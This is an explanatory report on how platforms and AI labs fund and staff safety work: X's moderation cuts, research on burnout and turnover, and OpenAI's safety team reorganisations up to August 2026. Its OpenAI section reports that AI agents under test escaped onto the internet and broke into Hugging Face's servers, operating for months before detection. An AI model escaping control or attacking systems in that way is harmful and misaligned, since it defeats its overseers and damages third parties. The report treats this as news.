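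The safety cuts may have lost X more in ad revenue than they saved on staff. Suppose each of the 1,213 people who left had cost $150,000 a year, which is probably too high for contract moderators. X would save about $180 million a year. Twitter's ad revenue was $4.5 billion in 2021, and X's was running at about $1.8 billion a year in mid-2025, a fall of $2.7 billion. If the safety cuts caused more than 7% of that fall, they lost X more revenue than they saved. Nobody has shown that they did, but 7% is a small share. The comparison treats lost revenue as lost profit, which is roughly right for ads because showing one more costs very little.

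### What hiding toxic posts costs a platform

That sum leaves out a cost that worried executives at Facebook, since users may spend less time on a cleaner platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this without any help from the companies. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group, who weren't told when the hiding began. For six weeks, it hid any text that software predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, which was about 7% of posts, comments and replies.

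The average toxicity of what these users saw fell by 73%. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%, and saw 27% fewer ads there. On Twitter they saw 6% fewer ads, or about one fewer every two days. At 2022 prices, Twitter loses about 32 cents a year per user. Facebook loses about $5.60, because its users saw a larger drop in the number of ads and its ads cost nearly four times as much as Twitter's.

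A 6% loss on all of Twitter's 2021 ad revenue would be $270 million a year. Adding the $180 million for staff brings the total cost of safety to about $450 million, a sixth of the $2.7 billion fall in revenue. On these rough figures, X lost money on its safety cuts only if they caused more than a sixth of that fall. The true threshold is probably lower, because the extension hid far more than Twitter's moderators removed.

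The participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that moderates alone may therefore lose users' time to its rivals. It would probably lose less if its rivals had to moderate too, so it could have a financial reason to accept regulation.

Hiding toxic posts from people also reduced the toxicity of what they wrote, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If a platform hid such posts from everyone, people would soon write fewer of them. An experiment on a few hundred scattered users can't measure that decline, because everyone around them is still writing as before.

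How much use a platform loses also depends on what it puts in place of the toxic posts. The extension left nothing in their place. In a trial with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, Kalra (2025) replaced the personalised feed with random posts, which cut exposure to toxic posts by 27% and use by 35%. Most of that loss presumably came from showing people videos they had no interest in, so the trial is weak evidence of how much use moderation would lose. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a trial of a gentler change with Bluesky, in which users enjoyed the redesigned feed even though they saw less contentious content. Enjoyment doesn't measure how many ads users see, but Facebook's "bad for the world" experiment similarly ended with a weaker version that reduced some harm without reducing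 visits.

### Why people engage with what they dislike

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that people don't always value what they choose to spend time on, although economists often infer that they do. For example, someone may hate seeing an insult but be unable to resist opening the replies. On this view, users in the browser experiment weren't necessarily worse off without the toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was weak evidence that they also wanted more money to read further posts like the hateful one, which would suggest that they disliked it. Profanity without hate had no such effect, and people found it more entertaining than a clean version.

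In a later experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*) hid toxic posts from some of 664 desktop users for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people above a screening threshold rose by about 12 percentage points. The researchers suggest that users may have felt lonelier or lost the comfort of comparing themselves with people who behave worse. This is one working paper with a surprising result, and people harassed by name may well react differently from people who only scroll past abuse. But a safety team that tracked only how much toxicity it removed would have counted hiding the posts as a success.

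### Losing use now and keeping users longer

Moderation can reduce how much people use a platform this month and still increase what the platform earns from them, if it makes them stay longer. Suppose a platform has a million users who each bring in $10 a year, and 10% of them leave every year. A safety measure lowers revenue per user by 6%, as in the Twitter result, but also reduces the share who leave to 8%. (The departure rates are invented.)

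| Revenue | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $10.0 million | $9.4 million |
| Year 4 | $7.29 million | $7.32 million |
| Total after 7 years | $52.2 million | $52.0 million |
| Total after 8 years | $57.0 million | $57.2 million |
| Total until every user has left | $100 million | $117.5 million |

The measure is worth 17.5% more over the users' lifetime, but it loses money in each of the first three years and takes eight years to pay for itself. An executive who expects to leave within three years would see only the loss. A company that cares less about distant income would need the measure to have a bigger effect on user departures to justify it.

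The evidence that safety has such an effect is thin. The best evidence is the long experiment at Meta that Motyl and Ellingson describe, but its figures are unpublished, so nobody can put real numbers in the table. X's experience is consistent with the idea. Motyl and Ellingson cite a Pew Research study in which most American Twitter users said they had taken a break from it or left in the past year. They also cite a 14% fall in its worldwide web traffic. Social Media Today reports that X's users now write about 350 million posts a day, down from the 500 million X claimed in 2023. But the SpaceX filing shows monthly users rising from 520 million in December 2025 to 550 million in March 2026. People also had many reasons to leave X or stay that were unrelated to moderation.

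### Layoffs at other platforms

Other companies cut safety staff soon after Twitter did. Motyl and Ellingson say social media companies laid off thousands of specialists in abuse and harmful content in 2023. In 2025 Platformer described rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft, and argued that Musk's example had encouraged Zuckerberg to follow, though more cautiously. Falling technology shares also prompted layoffs across whole companies, so a smaller safety team does not always mean that executives singled it out. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TikTok was cutting hundreds of jobs, many of them in Malaysia, and that the company's reason was a shift towards AI moderation.

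None of these companies has published figures as detailed as those X gave the Australian regulator, so it is hard to connect their cuts to any result. Investors were not put off, and Jackson notes that Meta's share price reached a record high after the company loosened its rules on hate speech and dropped its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, though Meta's AI plans may have mattered far more.

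Meta's own figures for the first quarter after that change are mixed. Meta said it had roughly halved mistaken removals in the United States. But bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Even small percentages of Facebook's traffic amount to a great many views. These effects came more from changes to the rules and enforcement software than from staff losses.

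Dropping an outside vendor can matter as much as layoffs. In 2025 X stopped using a vendor that detected child sexual abuse material and said it would rely on its own technology. NBC then found hundreds of posts an hour advertising such material, according to Platformer. The timing suggests the replacement worked badly, though nobody has published a count from before the switch.

The most informative comparison outside X is still Meta's China team, because Meta measured banned ads before, during and after the team's work. Employees at the companies that made layoffs in 2023 could probably find similar measurements in their records, but someone would have to give them time to look.

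## What interviews and surveys show about burnout and turnover

X told the Australian regulator how many safety staff had gone by May 2023, but not how many of them had left by choice or how those who stayed were coping. Most of what outsiders know about these questions comes from interviews.

### Burnout, trauma and moral injury

Under the definition Shulruff and Menking use, burnout develops over time and combines emotional exhaustion, detachment from other people and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Disturbing material can contribute to it, but so can working conditions alone. A policy manager who never sees a violent video might burn out after years of arguing for the same fix.

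Safety staff are usually exposed to traumatic events through recordings or victims' accounts. Staff who empathise with victims can develop symptoms like theirs, a condition called secondary traumatic stress. Long exposure can also change a person's beliefs about safety and trust, which is called vicarious trauma. Some of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said they now jumped to the worst explanation of events in their private lives.

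In *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) describe a third condition, moral injury, which is damage to someone's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. The concept comes from research on combat veterans. Skeadas and her co-authors argue that safety staff suffer it when their company ignores a harm it could reduce, or when a layoff ends the work that was reducing it. They give no measurements for safety staff and ask for more research, so this is still a hypothesis.

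The three conditions need different remedies. Software that blurs images can reduce exposure to gore, but it doesn't help a team with twice as much work as it can handle. Hiring would help that team, but not an employee who has to defend a rule she thinks will get people hurt.

### Four reasons for leaving

People leave safety jobs because of exhaustion, layoffs, objections to what the company is doing, or better job offers. Only the first is burnout, but a small budget can contribute to all four.

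A turnover rate that combines different reasons for leaving can be very misleading. Suppose 30 people leave a team of 100 in a year. The company lays off 18, seven find better jobs, four burn out and one resigns in protest. Turnover is 30%, but only 4% of the team left because of burnout.

The causes are harder to separate in real cases. An exhausted employee is more likely to answer a recruiter's call and may tell the company only about the higher salary. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation* (2023), Anika Navaroli, a former policy specialist at Twitter and Twitch, interviewed six Black Americans who had worked in trust and safety. One, whom she calls Kai, had changed career direction to avoid ruling on large amounts of hate speech. Kai was worn out partly by the material and partly by having to argue with colleagues about whether it was hateful, so trauma, burnout and moral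 injury could all have contributed.

Public resignations in protest seem rare at platforms, though researchers have resigned publicly over safety at OpenAI and Anthropic. After visiting the trust and safety field's main conference in 2025, Newton wrote that he knew of no leader in the field who had quit over the reversal of policies on hate speech and misinformation and then talked about it publicly (Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, 2025). Their silence is poor evidence that they approved, because people who object may stay quiet when jobs in their field are disappearing.

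### Interviews with 47 trust and safety professionals

Shulruff and Menking produced the most detailed recent study of people above the front line. They conducted 47 interviews between June 2023 and July 2024, mostly with current or former managers or directors. Thirty-four of the interviewees had worked in the field for at least ten years, and 35 lived in North America.

Safety staff have to keep explaining what they do before another team will help them, because their teams have a reputation as a cost centre. One interviewee, called Isaiah in the study, had once believed that his team was improving society, but he concluded that the company supported this work only "as long as it benefited the business".

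Interviewees also said they were responsible for outcomes they could not control. An investigator might receive six urgent cases in a day and have to decide whom to help first, knowing that a wrong choice could leave someone in danger. Other teams decided whether to build the tools or change the product. Several interviewees expected automation, outside vendors and new regulation to give them even less control. Regulation can protect a safety team's budget but also give its members less say over their work.

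One interviewee outside the United States said that her company had few senior safety leaders in India or the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, and that even when she worked late, she overlapped with American colleagues for only three or four hours. She thought people in the region had to work almost twice as hard for the same career opportunities.

Layoffs made all this worse. An interviewee called Carolyn said that every department was losing people but that trust and safety was "usually really gutted", which hurt users and the morale of the remaining staff. The study has no staffing figures to test her comparison. At X, at least, trust and safety was cut by 30%, much less than the workforce as a whole, although the cut to safety engineers was about as deep as the overall cut.

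Some of the distress had little to do with disturbing material. An interviewee called Josh, who rarely saw such material any more, said he had to "build personal resilience, and not to do with the content". He said he had been so frustrated on a recent Wednesday that he questioned what he was doing, but was over it by Friday. That is a bad week rather than burnout, but it shows that moving someone away from disturbing material doesn't remove every source of strain.

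Shulruff and Menking cite a global pay survey by the Trust & Safety Professional Association, which found that safety staff received benefits such as extra days off for mental health and subscriptions that protect them from people publishing their home addresses. Staff were less impressed by wellness apps, since they already spent all day looking at screens. An interviewee called Cassie said that nobody stopped her from taking sick leave, but that many more people would see harmful material if she did. Even if her company offers unlimited leave, she may not take it unless somebody else can do her work.

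Shulruff and Menking did not ask directly about trauma or coping. Interviewees who described exhaustion or numbness raised the subject themselves, so it is less likely that the questions suggested it. But the researchers did not use a burnout questionnaire or count how many people reported each symptom. The study is good evidence that these problems exist among experienced staff, but it provides little evidence of how common they are.

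Two smaller studies found similar problems. Moran, Schafer and colleagues (2025), a University of Washington team, interviewed 20 people about the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. According to Shulruff and Menking's summary, the team concluded that extreme content, job insecurity and public misunderstanding together harmed people's well-being. One participant, quoted by Jackson, suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do". Weigl and Bodó, in *Trust and Safety*, found that staff lacked the visibility, resources and authority to do their jobs properly.

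### Whether emotion helps people do the work

Shulruff and Menking argue that emotion is partly a professional skill for moderators, while most research treats it as a weakness that employers should protect them from. They borrow sociologist Mariana Craciun's framework, in which emotion motivates experts, helps them communicate with others and helps them solve problems. A safety specialist might use emotion in all three ways when calming a frightened user, working out which details of the report matter, and persuading an engineer to act on it.

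One interviewee, Corinne, said managers had worried that graphic material would be too upsetting for people who had experienced mental illness. She thought her own experience of mental illness helped her handle the material. If she is right, a company that screens out sensitive applicants, or trains its staff to feel less, could lose some of its best investigators. Shulruff and Menking conclude that companies should take responsibility for employees' well-being instead of leaving each employee to cope alone.

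The media scholar Amit Pinchevski argues, more darkly, that platforms pay for moderators' capacity to be traumatised, as long as the damage stays mild enough for them to keep working. The two views are compatible, since an employer can benefit from a skill and also wear out the person who has it. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees had more control over their work than most moderators, which may be why their emotions seemed more like an asset.

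One interviewee in the study disagreed, calling himself a mercenary who was paid for his time and had no use for the emotional side of the job. The interviews can't show whether he made worse decisions than his more empathetic colleagues. To find out, a company could give both kinds of employee the same past cases and compare their decisions with what later turned out to be true.

### Front-line moderators

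Outsourced reviewers see far more disturbing material than managers do, earn much less and have little choice about what they review. Earlier research on moderators, including a book by Sarah Roberts, found that quotas, accuracy targets and poor support made the effects of the material worse.

Of the studies that Shulruff and Menking review, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful measurements. They assessed the mental health of moderators in one international and one American sample. The risk of harm depended on a combination of exposure, working conditions and how individuals responded to stress, so the researchers recommend limiting exposure and changing the culture and pace of work. Distress may also make people judge their workplace more harshly, which could explain part of the link with working conditions.

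In a study by Spence and colleagues (2023), moderators who handle child sexual abuse material valued talking to colleagues, keeping work separate from home, and having others recognise that the job was important. They had mixed views on therapy, partly because they feared distressing the therapist, and said that tools meant to soften the material got in the way of their work. Buying such tools may therefore not solve the problem.

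Skeadas and colleagues describe lawsuits in Kenya by moderators who reviewed violent and sexual material for Meta and OpenAI through the contractor Sama, for as little as a couple of dollars an hour. The workers reported post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety, and dozens of them alleged unfair dismissal, suppression of their union or inadequate mental health support. These are allegations by people seeking compensation, and they can't show how common such illnesses are among moderators.

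In-house staff can be badly affected too. One of the six people interviewed in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article, who used the name Frankie, slept poorly, reacted to loud noises and had lost 30 pounds. Interviewees also said colleagues expected them to speak for all Black users, which added to their workload after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. Even so, none of the six said they would refuse the job if they could choose again.

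### Responsible AI staff

Responsible AI teams see less gore, so it is easier to separate the effects of resources from those of disturbing material. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) provides an early baseline from interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Fourteen did their responsible AI work individually, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

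Interviewees most commonly said that their employers judged them on work that generated revenue. Volunteers struggled to get credit in performance reviews, and some risked their careers to investigate models that were about to launch. In several cases, a company created a full-time team to look for problems only after volunteers had found possible bias, which is an odd way to fund safety work.

A few interviewees described stress related to the work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. Rakova and colleagues don't say how many left or why. The pandemic began between the interviews and that date, so some may have left for reasons unrelated to responsible AI.

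*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Many describe severe understaffing, which the review, citing six studies, calls a major cause of burnout. In other studies, practitioners said that colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose projects with more resources. Turnover figures don't include these colleagues because they never joined responsible AI projects.

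These counts measure how often researchers heard a complaint, not how many employees have it. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. Researchers who study the obstacles to responsible AI also tend to recruit people who have faced them.

The review also reports that fairness testing and documentation have become more routine since 2023, and that more companies have created dedicated jobs. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Practitioners in 2024 and 2025 still reported far fewer staff for responsible AI than for core development. But despite the trust and safety layoffs, conditions did not decline steadily over these years.

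Part-time arrangements also exist outside the technology industry. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports on eight boards that review algorithms at companies and other organisations. Five relied on volunteers, and three had no power to make decisions. One interviewee said it was hard to get timely reviews from people who had other jobs.

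### Red-teamers under pressure

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including five university researchers. The interviewees were aged 26 on average, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

The red-teamers' teams were usually smaller than the "blue teams" that defended the systems. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Some imbalance in numbers is reasonable, since fixing a weakness often takes more people than finding it. But rank mattered too, and one red-teamer said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win.

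Another red team broke into a weather prediction system and found a way to pause the sensors. The defenders couldn't fix the flaw. According to a member of the red team, furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. The safety work failed in this case because managers didn't want the result, not because anyone burned out or resigned.

Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, and one red-teamer said staff had to look after their own mental health. At one company, men who were uncomfortable reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This account comes mainly from one of the two women in the study. If it is accurate, low turnover on that team would reflect who felt able to refuse the work rather than good conditions.

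### From a small budget to weaker results

Together, these studies suggest a chain of causes. A small budget leaves too few people for the work, the overload exhausts them, and some leave. The team loses their knowledge, so it catches less harm. This pattern resembles Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, with the team losing experience in the way a factory loses working machines when it neglects maintenance.

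| Step | Best evidence | Measured or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget to overload | X's slower responses after its cuts, and staff accounts in many studies | Partly measured |
| Overload to burnout | Six studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, and Gauthier's assessments of moderators | Mostly reported |
| Burnout to departure | Individual accounts | Reported |
| Departure to lost knowledge | Interviews about reorganisations | Reported |
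| Lost knowledge to weaker results | A field study of missing documentation | Observed, but not after departures |

The evidence on lost knowledge comes mostly from reorganisations. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, Ali and colleagues (2023) found that reorganising teams disrupted institutional memory and important relationships. The interviews by Rakova and colleagues help explain why. Responsible AI staff often had no official route for raising a problem, so whether they could solve it depended on whom they knew and trusted. A reorganisation can break those connections even if every employee keeps their job.

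Written records can preserve some of the knowledge that would otherwise be lost when staff leave. Deng and colleagues cite a field study in which missing notes about how a team had built and measured a model made its test results ambiguous and hard to explain. Some companies now include documentation in performance targets, which gives staff a reason to write things down.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine a team of 100 that replaces everyone who leaves immediately. New staff contribute nothing while they learn the job, and each takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. (All these figures are invented, and nobody leaves during training.)

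| People who leave each year | Working capacity if learning takes six months | Working capacity if learning takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 91 people | 81 people |
| 30 | 81 people | 63 people |

Doubling turnover reduces this team's capacity by about a tenth if newcomers learn quickly, and by more than a fifth if they learn slowly. Halving the learning time helps exactly as much as halving turnover. Good records might therefore be a cheap way to offset some turnover, though they can't replace a departed colleague's friendships with engineers.

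In the two best-measured cases, X's cuts and the end of Meta's China anti-scam team, the company removed the staff itself, so burnout isn't needed to explain the worse results that followed. If burnout has an additional effect, results should also worsen at teams whose headcount has stayed the same. None of these studies tests for this.

### Who is missing from the interviews

Forty-five of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees still worked in the technology industry, in trust and safety or a closely related area, so the sample included almost no one who had burned out and left the industry. This probably makes the field look more bearable than it is, and may explain why so many interviewees spoke of passion and purpose. On the other hand, the researchers recruited volunteers at events and through other interviewees, and people with grievances may be more eager to talk.

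Fear also affects who takes part in interviews. Navaroli began hers before the mass layoffs, and some people who had already spoken to her then withdrew. They had another reason to be afraid, because Twitter's new owner had released internal messages that led to death threats against safety staff. Researchers may therefore hear least about the worst periods for these workers.

Interviewees' accounts of their own motives also need some caution. Shulruff and Menking found that the desire to protect users was by far the most common reason for doing the job. Denyer Willis (2023) concluded from 64 interviews and some direct observation that safety professionals mainly protect their companies. Staff can sincerely want to protect users and still spend most of the day on the company's concerns, so observing their work is a useful check on what they report.

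Neither Shulruff and Menking nor Rakova and colleagues give a turnover rate. Companies could use personnel records to calculate one for each kind of departure, and could survey staff anonymously with a standard burnout questionnaire. The most informative comparison would be with product engineers of similar seniority at the same company. If safety staff were more exhausted and left more often, and the gap grew after budget cuts, the argument that underfunding causes burnout would be much stronger.

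It is not yet clear how much of the unhappiness is specific to safety work. UW News (2025) describes a study in which people in various technology jobs discussed their work in a private chat group for five weeks after the industry's layoffs. Like safety workers, they often found their work unfulfilling and planned to stay in the industry.

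## OpenAI's safety teams from the 20% compute promise to 2026

Few companies publish how much they give their safety teams, so most evidence of underfunding comes from what employees say. OpenAI did publish a figure in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received anything close to 20%.

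### What the pledge promised

OpenAI's July 2023 promise covered 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", which excluded any chips it bought or rented later. The promised amount was therefore fixed, although many people remembered it as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread that amount over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said staff never learned how to calculate it. The promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

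A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share as the total grows. If OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and doubled its total every year (an invented growth rate), safety research that got A units in year n would have a share of A / (100 × 2^(n−1)).

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (200) | Year 3 (400) | Year 4 (800) | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
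| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Even on the most generous reading, safety research's share of compute would fall from a fifth to a fortieth. If compute tripled every year, safety research would get only 2% of the four-year total on that reading.

Growth in OpenAI's compute can't explain much of the shortfall, though, because the team lasted less than a year. With compute doubling every year, the first reading would still have given the team 11% of OpenAI's total after ten months, and the second 2.8%. The New Yorker estimated in 2026 that the team had received 1 to 2%. If that is a share of the company's total at the time, it fits only a plan that left most of the compute until the end, and OpenAI dissolved the team three years before then.

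In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said its 20% compute commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and that it was still honouring it. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI described Superalignment there as its main research bet on controlling superhuman AI and expected many teams to contribute. But that problem is narrower than safety work across the company, which could also include filters that stop today's ChatGPT from giving harmful answers. OpenAI would need those filters to sell the product anyway.

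On a literal reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its 20% compute promise. Checking whether it did would require compute records for each project and a fixed definition of which projects count as safety work.

### Refused requests and the resignations of 2024

OpenAI divided up its compute every quarter, and researchers who needed more between allocations could request "flex" compute. About six people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that executives routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

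These refusals are more informative than most rejected budget requests because OpenAI had publicly promised a specific amount of compute and the team had received far less. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas.

Office politics probably made the shortage worse. Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and board member, led Superalignment. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of the sources said it became harder to get compute after that, because nobody else on the team had enough standing with executives to argue for it. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

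Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That approach is defensible, but it moves resources away from the problem the pledge was meant to solve.

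Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

More safety staff left OpenAI that summer. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, said that about 30 staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that about 16 were left by August, a drop of nearly half. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo didn't think the staff had coordinated their departures, which he described as "people sort of individually giving up".

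This count comes from one former employee who could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving, so it may combine departures due to protest, exhaustion and better job offers, which a turnover study would separate. Some former Superalignment staff were doing similar work on other OpenAI teams. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 covers only researchers concerned with the long-term risks of AGI, so it isn't comparable with the 200 or so people who work on all kinds of safety at OpenAI in 2026.

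He also described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risks and said communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what OpenAI researchers could publish. Lawyers had a similar influence at Meta, according to its researchers' messages. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about AI risks crucial.

Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought at the time people were exaggerating the long-term danger. An OpenAI executive who agreed with them would have had an honest reason to put current products first. That reason became much weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

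### Time to test before launch

Safety evaluators need time with a model as well as compute. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, when they used to have months. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

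Whether automation can make up for lost time depends on how much it speeds up the search. Suppose testers have the same chance each day of finding a particular hidden danger, and need 30 days on average. Their chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/30). The last column assumes automation makes them four times faster.

| Testing time | Chance of finding the danger | Chance with automation |
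|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 61% |
| 30 days | 63% | 98% |
| 60 days | 86% | Over 99% |

In this invented example, automation nearly triples what a one-week test finds, but the test still finds less than a two-month test without automation. To match the two-month test, automation would have to make testing more than eight times faster.

Automation also works best on dangers that testers already know how to test for. It helps less with abilities they discover by trying odd things, or with behaviour that takes a long time to develop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face operated for months before anyone caught them, according to TNW. More computers would not let testers fit months of observation into a week, although simulations might show them some of that behaviour sooner.

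OpenAI could give its safety evaluators more time by having them start earlier. Chen, the chief research officer whose 2026 memo acknowledged shorter release cycles, told staff that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Evaluators who work on a model throughout its training have more time than just the days between its completion and its launch. But the finished model can have abilities that earlier versions lacked, so it needs its own tests.

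### The reorganisations of 2026

Chen's memo was part of the latest of several changes to OpenAI's safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists them in order.

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Dissolved Superalignment |
| October 2024 | Closed the AGI Readiness team as its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| February 2026 | Disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months |
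| July 2026 | Placed safety under research; the head of safety systems left |
| End of July 2026 | Split up the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times |

OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, which The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". In July the company appointed Mia Glaese to a new post, vice president of research and safety, and all safety teams began reporting to her. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first on an interim basis.

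OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree mostly about whether the Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, still exists. Both say that senior researchers in other groups now handle separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI told TNW that it had "not disbanded" the team and that these researchers all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves.

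The practical risk is that nobody combines the findings. A model might fall just short of the danger levels for cyberattacks and self-improvement, yet be dangerous because it can do both. According to OpenAI, Jain is the person who would notice this. A whole team previously had that job, but Jain has to do it while also running the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

Several other senior safety people left that summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, followed by Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there less than a year. Commercial executives were also leaving as OpenAI prepared to go public. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that the chief revenue officer, the second-in-command and a former chief operating officer all left within about a month. One source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders.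 The safety departures alone are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had turned against safety. Safety also wasn't the only work to stop being a separate effort, since Altman was telling staff to drop "side quests" and the company closed Sora, its video app.

### Separate teams or embedded staff

When Facebook dispersed its civic integrity team in 2020, its executives argued, as OpenAI's later did, that safety specialists do more good working beside the people who build the product.

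The main argument for embedding safety staff with model builders is that they learn more, and sooner. They can see a problem during training, when it is easier to fix, and can ask engineers directly why a test result looks odd. A separate team may get the model late and write a report that nobody acts on. TNW notes that many computer security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for these reasons.

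Critics of OpenAI's change, without alleging bad intentions, said a safety team reporting to the head of research has less leverage to delay a model the research division wants to finish. A separate, named team is also easier to hold to account, because regulators and colleagues know whom to ask about a warning after something goes wrong.

Both arguments can be right, because one concerns finding problems and the other concerns getting managers to act on them. The chance of stopping a dangerous launch is roughly the chance that safety staff find the problem multiplied by the chance that managers then act on it. Suppose embedded staff find 90% of serious problems and managers act on 60% of those, while a separate team finds 60% and managers act on 90% of those. Either arrangement would stop 54% of dangerous launches.

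A company could try to get both benefits by keeping evaluators beside the engineers but having them report to someone who can delay the launch and has no stake in it. Engineers might be less open with colleagues who report elsewhere. But in the invented example, the combined arrangement would stop 63% of dangerous launches even if the share of problems found fell from 90% to 70%.

Making a safety team separate doesn't guarantee it power either. Superalignment was a separate team with a cofounder in charge and a public promise of compute, but it couldn't get that compute. Its leaders could publish research, but they depended on other executives for chips.

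### The August 2026 slowdown

OpenAI's new arrangement faced a serious test within days. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). "Critical" is a danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rules it first set out in 2023 for measuring and containing severe risks.

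Li (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, reported that the evidence came from evaluations over the previous few days. OpenAI continued to test Astra but paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all use of the model and tightened its test environments. Li described this as one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model over security concerns.

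Eleven days later, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the pause covered only some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the Hugging Face attack and the Astra results as reasons. The company planned to secure its research environments, do more alignment research and expand its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer.

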